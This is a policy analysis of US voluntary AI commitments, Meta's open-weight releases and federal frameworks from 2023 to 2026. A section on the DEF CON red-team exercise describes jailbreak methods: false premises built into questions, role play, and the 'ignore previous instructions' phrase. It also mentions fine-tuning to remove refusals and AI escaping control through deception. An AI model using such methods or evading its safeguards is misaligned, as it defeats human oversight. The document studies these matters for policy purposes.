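The harder case would arise if Meta trained a future model beyond the frontier and sent the weights to approved researchers, and one of them posted the file on a message board. Whether the third commitment applied would depend on whether the weights were still "unreleased" when the researcher posted them.

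In ordinary usage, the weights of the first LLaMA counted as released once Meta had shared them with researchers. Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama* (2023), for example, described the model as "released in February" for research use only. On this reading, Meta's duty to guard the weights ends when it sends them out, so the later leak does not break Meta's promise.

A model could also be considered unreleased until the general public can get it. The phrase "unsanctioned release" supports this reading, because it fits a leak from a small group to the whole internet very well. But Meta would then also have had to limit access to people whose jobs required it and store the weights securely, which it could hardly do once the files were on computers belonging to hundreds of universities. Under this reading, Meta would have broken its promise by sharing the weights so freely, before the leak made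 this obvious.

Kahn could therefore be right about a model beyond the frontier, though "clearly" is too strong. His case is stronger under the fact sheet, which he quoted, because its sentence on release covers models of any strength and Meta did not intend the public to have LLaMA, whatever the senators suspected. Meta might reply that it released the weights only to researchers, as it intended, and that somebody else released them to everyone. The public would find that a poor defence, and public pressure is the main way to enforce a voluntary pledge.

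The commitment would not have done much to prevent the leak either, because insider-threat programmes are meant mainly to detect threats from a company's own staff, and Presser had inferred that an approved applicant posted LLaMA.

### Llama 2 and Meta's answer

If the commitments had been in force on 18 July, Meta could still have released Llama 2 without breaking either version. The full text did not cover the model. Meta would also have met the fact sheet's conditions, because it clearly intended the release and could cite months of red-teaming to show that it had considered the risks.

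Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, had made both arguments before the commitments came out. In an Axios interview published on 19 July, he said Llama 2 did not belong in the same category as "frontier models", and that Meta's models were "much, much dumber" than artificial general intelligence. On weapons, he said tests had found "very marginal" issues that Meta could easily mitigate. His wording nearly matches that of Meta's paper on Llama 2 and adds no detail about the tests. Two days later, Clegg represented Meta at the White House.

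The interview shows that Meta was already defending the release of Llama 2 by arguing that it was not a frontier model. It does not prove that Meta had shaped the scope clause to protect Llama 2, since Clegg had an obvious reason to play down a new open model anyway.

Kahn asked Meta how its advocacy of open models fit with its promise about weights. A spokesperson replied that openness spread the benefits of AI and let an open community continually find and fix vulnerabilities. The spokesperson added that Meta had tested Llama 2 and trained it to resist the prompts that its own experts and "select external partners" thought people were most likely to use for crime, hateful content or unqualified advice.

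The answer repeats Meta's general case for openness and does not mention the promise about weights. Kahn inferred that Meta would "fall back on the argument" that it had considered the security risks whenever it published a model. That seems right, and Meta would have been entitled to make that argument, because the promise requires nothing more.

The answer did not address Kahn's main worry, that anyone with the weights could remove the safeguards. He concluded that there was "no way to guarantee" the safety of open-source AI, and that the commitments showed the administration had not yet come to terms with this. His first point is weaker than it seems, because no developer can guarantee the safety of a closed model either, though it can step in afterwards. His criticism of the administration is more persuasive. Meta was among the seven companies, and the White House mentioned releasing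 weights in its announcement without indicating how a company should weigh openness against the risk of misuse.

### Did the companies disagree?

In a GovAI commentary that gives their own views and not the organisation's, Ee and O'Brien noted that the announcement gave no details on how a company should decide to release weights intentionally. They attributed the lack of a common position to the companies' differences over open models. Most of the companies other than Meta, they wrote, were reluctant to publish their weights and sometimes cited the danger of misuse.

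The companies' public positions support this. Sutskever of OpenAI and Amodei of Anthropic warned in 2023 about where open models were heading. Suleyman, whose company also made the commitments, told 80,000 Hours that publishing every new generation of frontier models would probably spread "state-like powers" to small groups and perhaps individuals.

Suleyman, by contrast, did not think that publishing Llama 2 had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and he said it was "actually good" that such models were available. He worried about models two to four orders of magnitude beyond those of 2023. He admitted that, as the head of a well-funded company with a closed model, he had "a total conflict of interest".

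This makes the disagreement more relevant to the July text. The commitments were mostly about models stronger than any that existed, so a rule on publishing weights would have applied to the models Suleyman and Meta disagreed about. The companies could perhaps have agreed that Llama 2 was acceptable, but that would not have helped them write the rule.

But the gap may have been narrower than the slogans suggest. Clegg told Axios that Meta did not automatically publish every model, and he had written the week before that safety sometimes required keeping a model closed. Everyone might have accepted a modest rule, such as requiring companies to test a model with its safeguards removed before publishing the weights. Nobody outside the talks knows whether anyone proposed such a rule.

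There is little direct evidence about the negotiations. Bloomberg Government reported that the commitments followed "months of behind-the-scenes lobbying", without mentioning open weights. The New York Times called the result "largely the lowest common denominator", as one would expect if the companies had dropped whatever they couldn't agree on. But the article was judging the finished text and did not describe any argument about releasing models. Suleyman mentioned in his interview that he was "at the table" at the White House, but did not say what the companies had discussed there. Disagreement among the companies is therefore a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it comes from what they said elsewhere.

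The White House may also have seen less need to settle the matter in a voluntary pledge. According to the New York Times, officials were preparing an executive order on the harder problem of keeping new AI programs away from China, possibly including limits on the export of language models. Or the White House may not have made up its mind, as Kahn suspected.

The White House left the gap in place after people noticed it. Scharre and Kahn had both criticised the sentence on release by 25 July, but the fact sheet of 12 September, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), repeats it word for word. The eight companies included Stability AI, which was known for publishing its weights. Staff may have wanted to offer the new companies the same terms as the first seven, though they did rewrite the scope clause for them.

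## How testing, reporting and watermarking applied to downloadable models

The White House wrote the July commitments to cover both open and closed models. They included red-teaming, sharing information, rewarding people who report flaws, watermarking and public reports. In practice, most of them suit closed models better. A developer that runs its own service can act on a newly discovered flaw at any time, but one that publishes weights can fully correct a model only before releasing it.

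### Red-teaming before release

The companies agreed to have their own staff and independent experts red-team each major new model within scope, meaning one beyond the frontier. The White House text lists five areas that need particular attention:

- whether a model makes it easier to build or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- whether it helps people find and exploit software flaws
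- what it can do when connected to tools and other systems, including physical ones
- whether it can copy itself
- societal risks such as bias

These tests take more work for an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model decides which tools it can use, so testers can check those, but anyone who has a model's weights can connect it to any tool. Some users will also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, so testers would need to fine-tune a copy in the same way and test that too. The companies did not promise to test their models with other tools or to test fine-tuned copies.

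The White House noted that hacking skills can help defenders and "might be appropriate to include in a system". A company with a closed model can offer those skills to security firms it has vetted and refuse everyone else. If it publishes the weights, attackers get the same skills as defenders.

Once an open model is released, a bad test result can change little, but the companies did not promise to base their release decisions on test results.

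### Rewards for finding flaws

The companies recognised that models would still have weaknesses after red-teaming, so they promised to reward outsiders who reported them, as software companies have long done through "bug bounties". With an open model, though, the developer can fix a reported weakness only in the next version.

In August 2024, 495 hackers competed for cash by testing OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), a panel that included members of OLMo's safety programme paid people who showed that the public needed more information about the model's purpose, abilities or dangers. The panel then decided how to change OLMo's documentation. Updating the documentation was sensible because it lets people who build on an open model work around its flaws, but it does not stop anyone who wants to exploit them.

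Open weights make it easier to look for flaws. Researchers who test a closed model depend on the developer's permission, and they risk losing their accounts if they keep asking for harmful answers. Wang and colleagues cite researchers who argue that companies' policies discourage outside testing for this reason. Someone with a copy of the weights can test the model for as long as they like without an account. Testers therefore need bounties less to get access to open models than to closed ones, but a bounty can still encourage them to report what they find.

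### Watermarks

The companies promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, with either a watermark or a record of the content's origin. The mark should identify the service or model but need not identify the user. They also promised tools to let people check whether a particular system had made a given picture or recording.

A closed service can add a watermark before an image leaves its servers, but people who run an open model themselves can skip a separate program that adds one. A developer can instead train the model to produce watermarked images. This is harder to undo, but users can still fine-tune the model or edit the image to remove the watermark. Most people won't bother, so watermarks can still help label ordinary images. They are much less useful against deliberate fakes, and failing to detect a watermark is weak evidence that an image is real.

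The watermarking promise covered only systems that a company introduced after developing its watermark. Copies of Stable Diffusion already in circulation would never have needed one, even if Stability AI had signed in July.

The watermarking promise also left out text. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that people could still use AI to write unlabeled disinformation. They added that text is technically difficult to watermark, but they didn't know whether this was why the companies had left it out. Llama 2 produces only text, so the promise would not have applied to it even if it had been the most powerful model in the world.

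### Public reports

Public reporting works at least as well for open models as for closed ones. For each significant new release within scope, the companies promised to describe their safety tests, the model's important limitations, its effects on risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial tests used to judge whether it was fit for release.

Outsiders can check a report on an open model by rerunning the tests on the same weights. But the report covers only the version the developer published, and it is of little use for judging the many altered versions that other people soon make.

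The companies could leave out of their reports any details of dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to disclose. This exception is hard to apply to open models. Businesses that use the weights need to know about a dangerous capability to guard against it, but publishing the details also informs attackers, and the developer cannot remove the capability from the attackers' copies.

### Sharing information

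The companies promised to set up or join a forum where they could share safety standards and information about risks, including attempts to get round safeguards. Meta did not help found the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, and joined only in May 2024, along with Amazon. According to the forum's announcement, new members had to show that they were developing or deploying frontier models and had a record of building in safety measures. Meta might not have met the first requirement with Llama 2, but there is no direct evidence of why it joined late.

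Meta, which this promise covered from the start, claimed to have met it by publishing material on what its models could and could not do. Wang and colleagues rejected this claim because they gave credit only for sharing information with companies or governments beyond what was already public. Their reading fits the commitment, which calls for sharing "among companies and governments".

Meta's approach makes more sense for open models than for closed ones. If somebody finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards of many models, members of a private forum can quietly fix their own services. But the thousands of businesses running Llama are not members, and Meta can warn them all only by telling the public, including attackers.

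### The DEF CON exercise

The White House also backed a public test of leading models at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. On 3 May 2023, a White House official told reporters that the organisers would report any flaws to the companies "to let them mitigate those issues".

Eight developers supplied models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. Of these, Meta and Stability AI were the best known for publishing weights. Meta was not in the May announcement. It signed on later, although the people working on its models had wanted to join with everyone else, according to *Generative Red Team Recap* by AI Village, one of the event's three organisers.

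In August, 2,244 people took part over two and a half days. Each had 50 minutes at a laptop to attempt as many of 21 challenges as possible, such as getting a model to invent a landmark or reveal a hidden credit card number. The organisers did not tell them whose model they were attacking. Participants submitted their best attempts to judges, who awarded points, and the three highest scorers each won a graphics processor. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages.

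The organisers published their findings the following April. These are some of the success rates in ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*:

| What participants tried to get the model to do | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|
| Get a calculation wrong | 76% |
| Give false information about geography | 61% |
| Give false information about the law | 45% |
| Overcorrect for bias, for example by praising only minority groups | 40% |
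| Call one group of people less valuable than another | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 20% |

These percentages exaggerate how easily the models failed, because people submitted only 2,702 attempts, presumably ones they thought had worked. The differences between the challenges are more informative. It was much easier to get the models to make errors than to say something hateful.

The best way to mislead a model was to build a false claim into the question. When one participant asked how the world economy was affected by Qatar being the biggest iron producer, the chatbot described the country's large reserves of high-quality ore, though Qatar isn't a significant producer. Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, a well-known trick, failed in all 580 tries. ITPro Today reported that the models mostly resisted familiar versions of role play, such as being asked to play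 an evil twin, but the organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), lists role play among the methods that worked.

The exercise showed that members of the public can find flaws in AI models, but it revealed little about open weights. Open models carry different risks because people can fine-tune them, and participants could only type messages to the models. The organisers called it an event for "closed-source API models".

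The results also can't be used to compare Meta with its closed rivals, because the organisers did not label the answers by company. Even with labels, a comparison would have been difficult, because some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied complete systems with extra filters.

The organisers had agreed to wait six months before disclosing flaws publicly, following a practice from software security. The delay gives a developer time to prepare a fix, but people who keep an old copy of an open model are still exposed when the flaws become public.

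Alan Mislove, an official in the White House science office, wrote in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) that the event "aligns with" the July commitments, including their promise of outside testing. This is right in principle, but the organisers grouped the challenges under factual accuracy, bias, misdirection and cybersecurity, so the event did little to address the biological and chemical dangers that came first on the White House's list. It also did not test whether any particular model was fit to release.

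### How the companies scored

Two years after the commitments, Wang and colleagues published the first comprehensive assessment of whether the 16 signatories had kept them. They scored each company on 30 questions, using only what it had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point when those documents showed the company had done what the question asked.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, the latest to sign, scored lowest at 13%. Meta and Amazon each scored 67%, behind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Stability AI scored 37%.

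| Commitment | Meta | Average | Where Meta lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 67% | 35% | No evidence of testing whether models could copy themselves, or the effects of tool use |
| Sharing information | 75% | 53% | No evidence of sharing non-public information with the government |
| Protecting weights | 0% | 23% | No evidence of specific protection for Llama weights, and only a stated intention to detect insider threats |
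| Rewards for reporting flaws | 50% | 34% | An existing bounty programme covered its language models, but Meta set up no new one |
| Marking audio and images | 100% | 92% | None |
| Public reports | 71% | 64% | No discussion of bias, or results of adversarial tests, for Llama 3.3 |
| Research on harm to society | 75% | 55% | No evidence of giving its trust and safety team enough resources or authority |
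| AI for society's problems | 67% | 35% | No programme to help citizens understand AI, which no company had |

Some of these scores may be misleading. Meta got a point for outside red-teaming partly because it took part in the DEF CON exercise, which tested much less than the July text asks for. It arguably deserved the point it lost on rewards. The companies had promised either to set up a bounty, contest or prize or to include AI systems in an existing programme. Wang and colleagues scored these as two separate questions, so a company that did only one, as Meta did, got half marks even though it had kept its promise.

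They also give inconsistent averages for protecting weights, 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, because Palantir gets full marks in their charts but zero in their text. Meta scored zero in both.

Wang and colleagues used the same 30 questions to assess companies that publish weights and companies that don't. They gave companies that make no audio or images full marks for watermarking, reasoning that the promise did not apply to them. They made no such allowance for Meta on protecting weights, even though Meta had published the weights of Llama 3.3, the model whose documentation they checked. The question still matters for Meta, because it has to protect models before their release and any models it decides not to release. A zero for Meta is therefore little evidence about Llama 3.3 and doesn't show how well Meta guarded its other weights.

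Public documents can show that a company has a policy or ran a test, but not that the policy works. A missing document doesn't mean that the company did nothing, since only one of the companies' promises, to issue public reports, required them to publish anything. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could help thieves, but argue that firms could disclose more, since at least one company had met each of the criteria on protecting weights.

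The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed anything. Companies that signed in July averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September, but Wang and colleagues suspected that the July signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. To measure the effect, they would have needed to know what each company was doing before it signed and what it would have done if it hadn't signed.

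### What Meta published and what it held back

Meta continued to publish weights after July 2023, and by the following March it had told NTIA in comments that it decided which ones to release "on a case-by-case basis", because fixed procedures soon go out of date. Its examples of models it had kept back included Audiobox, which generates speech and other sounds, and a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. For Audiobox, Meta released only a demonstration and a paper, and gave access to a small group of researchers, because people could use such a tool to impersonate someone's voice.

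These examples show that Meta sometimes declined to release a model openly. But the danger of Audiobox is obvious, and Meta's comments do not explain what would make a language model too dangerous to release. For some highly advanced models, Meta suggested giving the weights to researchers first, to allow time to understand the risks. It had tried that with the first LLaMA, and the weights leaked within days.

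Meta also told NTIA that business needs could justify keeping a model closed, citing estimates that training a single model would cost more than $1 billion within a few years. A company may therefore withhold weights for commercial reasons rather than out of caution.

Meta's testing improved with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes an experiment on chemical and biological weapons. Harris and Zuckerberg's argument at the Senate forum had lacked this kind of evidence. Teams of two spent six hours planning a fictitious attack. Some had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 with search and other tools. Experts judged the plans and found no significant advantage for the teams with the model. This is much better evidence than the single sentence on weapons in the Llama 2 paper, because it measures the risk the model adds beyond internet access. However, the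 experiment did not test whether anyone could have made the weapon they planned.

Meta set out its rule of holding back a risky model until safeguards reduce the danger in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, which covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The rule is closer to what the senators had asked for in June 2023 than anything in the July commitments. It also departs from Meta's argument to NTIA eleven months earlier that the company should judge each case separately.

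### Where Meta stands in 2026

Meta's practice is now mixed. It followed the closed Muse Spark with an upgrade, described in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, in July.

On 10 August, Meta published the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and said it planned to release more open models soon, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Muse Glimmer has 30 billion weights and runs on a personal computer with one graphics card. Meta chose the Apache 2.0 licence, as Davison (2026) reported in *Meta launches open AI model*. Apache 2.0 is a standard open source licence, without the 700-million-user limit or the list of banned uses that Meta attached to Llama 2.

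In an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg warned against letting a few companies or governments control advanced AI. He also defended distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, and argued that people should be able to "learn from anything you can observe". Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, reported the essay but did not compare it with Meta's 2023 licence terms, which forbade people to use Llama 2's output to improve rival models.

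Meta has been slower to decide about its strongest models. On 2 September it released Muse Spark 1.3, which its chief AI officer called competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta still planned to publish the weights of the previous version, 1.2, but had not decided whether to publish those of 1.3.

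## What the executive order and later administrations did about open weights

No federal rule has settled the question that the July commitments left open, so Meta can choose whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark. President Biden ordered a study of open weights in October 2023. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and promoted open models. In August 2026, his officials introduced a voluntary testing programme that reportedly excludes open models.

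### Biden's order of October 2023

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Under the July commitments, each company had judged for itself whether a model was more powerful than the frontier. The order had legal force and defined the models it covered partly by the harm they could do.

It called them "dual-use foundation models". NTIA reproduces the definition, which has four parts:

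- The model learns from broad data, generally without labels added by people.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights.
- It is useful in a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

In his executive order, Biden gave three examples of dangerous tasks that an AI model might perform: making it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception.

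The order's wording about easy modification matters for open weights because a model that refuses to help a hacker still meets the definition if users could remove the refusals. The order applied even to models released with safeguards, and the July text had no equivalent provision. Llama 2's safeguards would therefore not have exempted it, and its largest version was big enough to qualify. Harris and Zuckerberg had argued at the Senate forum about whether it was dangerous enough, but they had no proper test to settle the question.

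Officials wanted to hear about powerful models before testing was complete, so Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president demand information from industry. Companies developing these models had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of their red-teaming. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The lower threshold partly addressed Fist's complaint that the July commitments missed specialised systems.

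This threshold was easier to apply than the July scope clause, but it was high. Llama 3.1 405B, the best model Meta published in 2024, outscored the GPT-4 of 2023 but took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, less than 40% of the threshold. A company above the threshold had to report to the government but did not need permission to publish the weights, even if it had reported a worrying test result.

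### Section 4.6 and the consultation

Biden dealt with open weights separately, in section 4.6 of the order. According to the order, publishing weights could bring substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards. Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to consult companies, academics and civil society groups about models with widely available weights, and to report back with recommendations within 270 days. Section 4.6 placed no restrictions on open weights, but it began an official review of the question the companies had avoided in July.

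The job went to NTIA, which issued a request for comment in February 2024. The agency asked how to define "open" and "widely available," how the risks of open weights compared with those of closed models, and whether other parts of a model, such as its training data, mattered too. It also asked what benefits open weights had, what the government could do, and how policy could keep up as models improved. NTIA received 332 comments and held two public events.

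Meta defended deciding on each release separately in its submission. OpenAI supported both open and controlled releases in principle, but argued for the value of keeping control. It described working with Microsoft to find state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and closing their accounts. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines, where OpenAI would not have seen them.

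This is a good example of what a closed developer can do that Meta cannot. It is weaker evidence that open weights would have caused much harm, since OpenAI had found that its models gave the hackers little that existing tools did not. OpenAI, like Meta, was defending its business model.

### What NTIA concluded

In its July 2024 report, NTIA found the evidence "not sufficient" to determine either that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted or that they never would be.

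NTIA reached this position by looking at marginal risk, which it measured against closed models, smaller models that fell outside Biden's definition, and existing technologies. If a criminal can get the same help from a closed chatbot or a search engine, a rule against open models alone burdens open developers without protecting anyone. NTIA wanted to avoid stricter rules for open models than for other systems posing a similar risk. Zuckerberg had made much the same point when he told Harris that anyone could find the weapon information online.

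A weakness of this approach is that the baseline moves. Once a developer publishes a model, it becomes part of the existing technology against which officials judge the next one. Ten releases might each add only a little risk but together add a lot, and an official who looked only at the newest model each time could approve all ten. NTIA's plan to monitor the whole field, not just single releases, partly addresses this problem.

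The report considers three broad approaches, which are to restrict open weights, to monitor them while building the capacity to respond, and to accept or promote them. NTIA chose monitoring, and proposed that the government do it in three steps:

1. **Collect evidence.** The government would encourage standards, fund research, and compel audits and disclosures if appropriate. This would include closed models.
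2. **Evaluate it.** Officials would develop benchmarks and measure the lag between a capability appearing in the leading closed models and the same capability appearing in open ones.
3. **Act on it.** They could restrict access to a model or reduce the risk in other ways.

The plan makes good use of the lag between closed and open models. If a closed model is very good at breaking into computer networks, an open model will probably have the same skill later, and officials can use the lag to estimate how long they have to prepare. The method fails if an open model gains the skill first, or if the lag becomes too short for a useful response.

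NTIA left several things vague, including how much evidence would justify a restriction and which agency would have the legal power to impose one. It also admitted that its report offered "relatively little insight" into future releases. Still, the report was the government's first direct answer on publishing weights. NTIA concluded that developers could continue for now and that the government should be ready to change its position.

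### Revocation and the action plan of 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and signed a replacement three days later, according to AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*. The law firm Linklaters, in *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*, describes the revocation as a sign that the new administration wanted lighter regulation. The revocation also ended the duty to report on very large models. It made little difference to people publishing weights, because the order had never limited what they could publish. It did more harm to NTIA's plan, which depended on the government gathering information that companies would not otherwise share.

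In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which shifted federal policy from monitoring open models to promoting them. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the administration has argued that open models cut costs, help academic research, and let companies and governments use AI without sending sensitive information to a closed-model provider. The plan described leading American open models as strategically valuable because they could become global standards. It let developers choose between open and closed releases, and it directed NTIA to encourage small businesses to adopt open models.

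Most of the benefits on that list had appeared in NTIA's report a year earlier, but the action plan treated the risks differently. NTIA had described rivalry with other countries as a source of both risks and benefits, because foreign militaries and American hospitals can download the same American weights. The action plan gave most weight to the possibility that Chinese companies would supply the world's open models if American companies did not.

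### The testing order of June 2026

Concern about hacking led the government to return to testing. Nextgov reported that in April 2026 Anthropic withheld its first Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws, and that other developers soon had models with similar abilities. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

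The order directed several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, the government's electronic spying agency, decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model it was building was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing a covered model with other trusted partners, and help the government choose those partners, who would use their early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

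Trump also ruled out reading this part of the order as requiring a licence or compulsory approval to release a model. The exclusion covers "publication" and "distribution" as well as development, so it explicitly protects open releases. Otherwise the order does not distinguish between open and closed models, and a model with strong enough hacking abilities would have met its definition either way.

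This order covers a much narrower range of dangers than Biden's. Its threshold concerns only cyber capabilities and leaves out biological weapons and loss of human control. It goes further in one respect, because officials can test the model itself instead of relying on a company's report. CSIS, a Washington think tank, doubted that the order would change much, noting in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements to let a Commerce Department centre test their models before release.

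The order puts the government first, then trusted partners, then everyone else. This sequence suits a closed model because the developer can give a bank an account on its servers and cancel it later. Sharing an open model's weights early with a dozen partners would mean giving them the file, as Meta did with LLaMA, and trusting them not to post it.

### The framework of August 2026

The framework that officials presented to AI companies at the White House on 4 August excluded open models. The administration did not publish it, so outsiders know about it from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining "state-of-the-art" or the risks. The framework also states that nothing in it should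 be read as restricting open models after their release.

Several news organisations independently reported the exclusion. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, cited three people familiar with the policy. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the exemption covered open models made by American companies and named Nvidia as a company that would benefit. The blog of SmarterX, an AI training company, cited a Reuters report that Meta's Llama would go untested and a Bloomberg report that Chinese open models also appeared to be exempt. The exclusion itself is therefore fairly well established, but its exact wording is not.

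The programme's conditions for closed models resemble the July commitment on protecting unreleased weights but are more detailed. Axios reported that during the 30 days companies would limit which employees could access the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it.

The programme is voluntary, but companies may not feel free to refuse. Executives told the Wall Street Journal that it would be risky to skip the review, particularly if safety concerns came up afterwards. In June the administration had also abruptly imposed an export control order on two of Anthropic's models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. The exemption matters more to open developers if companies without one feel pressure to take part.

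### Weaker in 2023, open in 2026

The July 2023 commitments and the August 2026 framework both leave out most of the open models that people use. The commitments covered only models stronger than the frontier, whether or not anyone could download them, while the framework excludes any model with open weights, however strong it is.

| Model | July 2023 commitments | Biden's reporting duty | August 2026 framework, as reported |
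|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, stronger than all others | Inside | Inside, if its training used enough computing | Inside, if it poses a national security risk |
| Open-weight, stronger than all others | Inside | Inside, if its training used enough computing | Outside |
| Closed, well behind the leaders | Outside | Outside, unless its training was unusually large | Outside |
| Open-weight, well behind the leaders, such as Llama 2 | Outside | Outside, unless its training was unusually large | Outside |

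The result for Llama 2 would be the same under all of the policies. Only the second row changes, for an open model that led the field in hacking, which is also the case where a test before release is worth the most. The July text would have required red-teaming and public reporting for that model, while the 2026 framework would require nothing of its developer.

The 2026 line is easier to apply in one respect, since people can usually agree on whether a model can be downloaded but may disagree about which model is best. But the framework applies before release, when "open" describes only the developer's plan. That plan can change or be unsettled, as Meta's was for Muse Spark 1.3. A developer could submit a closed model for review and publish the weights a few months later, or skip review by announcing an open release and then keep the model closed. Reports of the framework do not explain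 how officials would treat either case. The problem may not arise for Meta soon, since people familiar with the framework told the Journal that Meta's models might not count as state-of-the-art.

### The reasons for the exemption

The White House had not commented on the exemption when Tech Brew wrote about it, so explanations for it have to rely on officials' remarks on related subjects, anonymous sources and reporters' guesses.

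Competition with China is the best-supported consideration. On the day officials presented the framework, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told a security conference that the administration wanted American open-source AI to be competitive and "the preferential adoption by planet Earth". According to Nextgov, he also said formal regulation would strangle the industry and be out of date within 48 hours. A test of up to 30 days would burden American developers but not their Chinese competitors. This concern is real, though modest if the test is voluntary and applies only to the few strongest models.

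Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models did not yet have the advanced capabilities of the top American ones. If so, testing them in August 2026 would have told officials little that they had not already learned from closed models. This repeats the 2023 argument, which supports a capability threshold better than it supports an exemption for openness. If open models are too weak to matter, the words "state-of-the-art" already exclude them. The exemption makes a difference only once an open model is strong enough to count as state-of-the-art, and the argument from weakness no longer applies to such a model.

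Under the June order, officials measure a model's hacking ability, and that measurement stays accurate even if users remove the model's refusals. Tech Brew suggested that a safety review of open weights would be "pretty toothless" because anyone can remove the safeguards after downloading them, but this objection would apply if officials were testing the safeguards. If anything, the measurement is more informative for an open model, because the public will get the ability that officials measured.

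Industry had also been lobbying. Eleven days before the meeting, more than 200 companies and organisations signed an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included five of the seven companies that made the July commitments (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), but not Anthropic. The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of them after release, and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

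Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* gives some support to the point about defenders. It accepts the criticism that open models lack the guardrails of closed ones, but adds that those guardrails can stop a security team from using a closed model to find and patch holes in other people's software. Neither argument is a case against testing. The signatories opposed a ban and "premature restrictions", and they praised openness partly because it allows rigorous evaluation and red-teaming. A government test before release would be compatible with nearly everything in their letter, so the exemption gave them more than they had publicly asked for.

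### The objections

Nextgov questioned how the administration would assess the security of a technology it wants the whole world to adopt. A foreign hospital or ministry choosing an American open model would have no government test to rely on.

Some critics quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) thought the exemption would help China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that the best open-source models and the best Chinese models largely overlap, and that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said the treatment of open models could give Chinese companies a "boost".

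Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, pointed out that the framework depends on developers cooperating before release, so it was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two Chinese model families. Adding open models to it would have slowed American developers without affecting Chinese ones. Axios listed several other measures that officials had considered for Chinese models, including making American companies that host them accept liability for security breaches, and putting their makers on the Entity List, which cuts foreign companies off from American suppliers unless they get a licence. None of these measures would recall the copies that people already have.

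Some officials worried that the exemption could create a double standard, according to a WIRED report summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026). If only closed models can earn the government's approval, businesses may hesitate to use an open model, even a cheaper one. The officials feared that this would discourage American companies from building open models, the opposite of what the administration wanted. They also recognised that subjecting open models to a 30-day test could hold back development.

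Both left and right criticised the secrecy. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, accepted that the government might need to classify the tests but told the Daily Signal there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, also objected, and Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom of information request for the text. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported all three responses. Meta and Nvidia, which both publish weights, attended the White House meeting, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. But Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, found that officials had left most open-source developers out of the preview. Those developers have to learn from press reports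 that they are exempt, and would have to learn the same way if the exemption ended.

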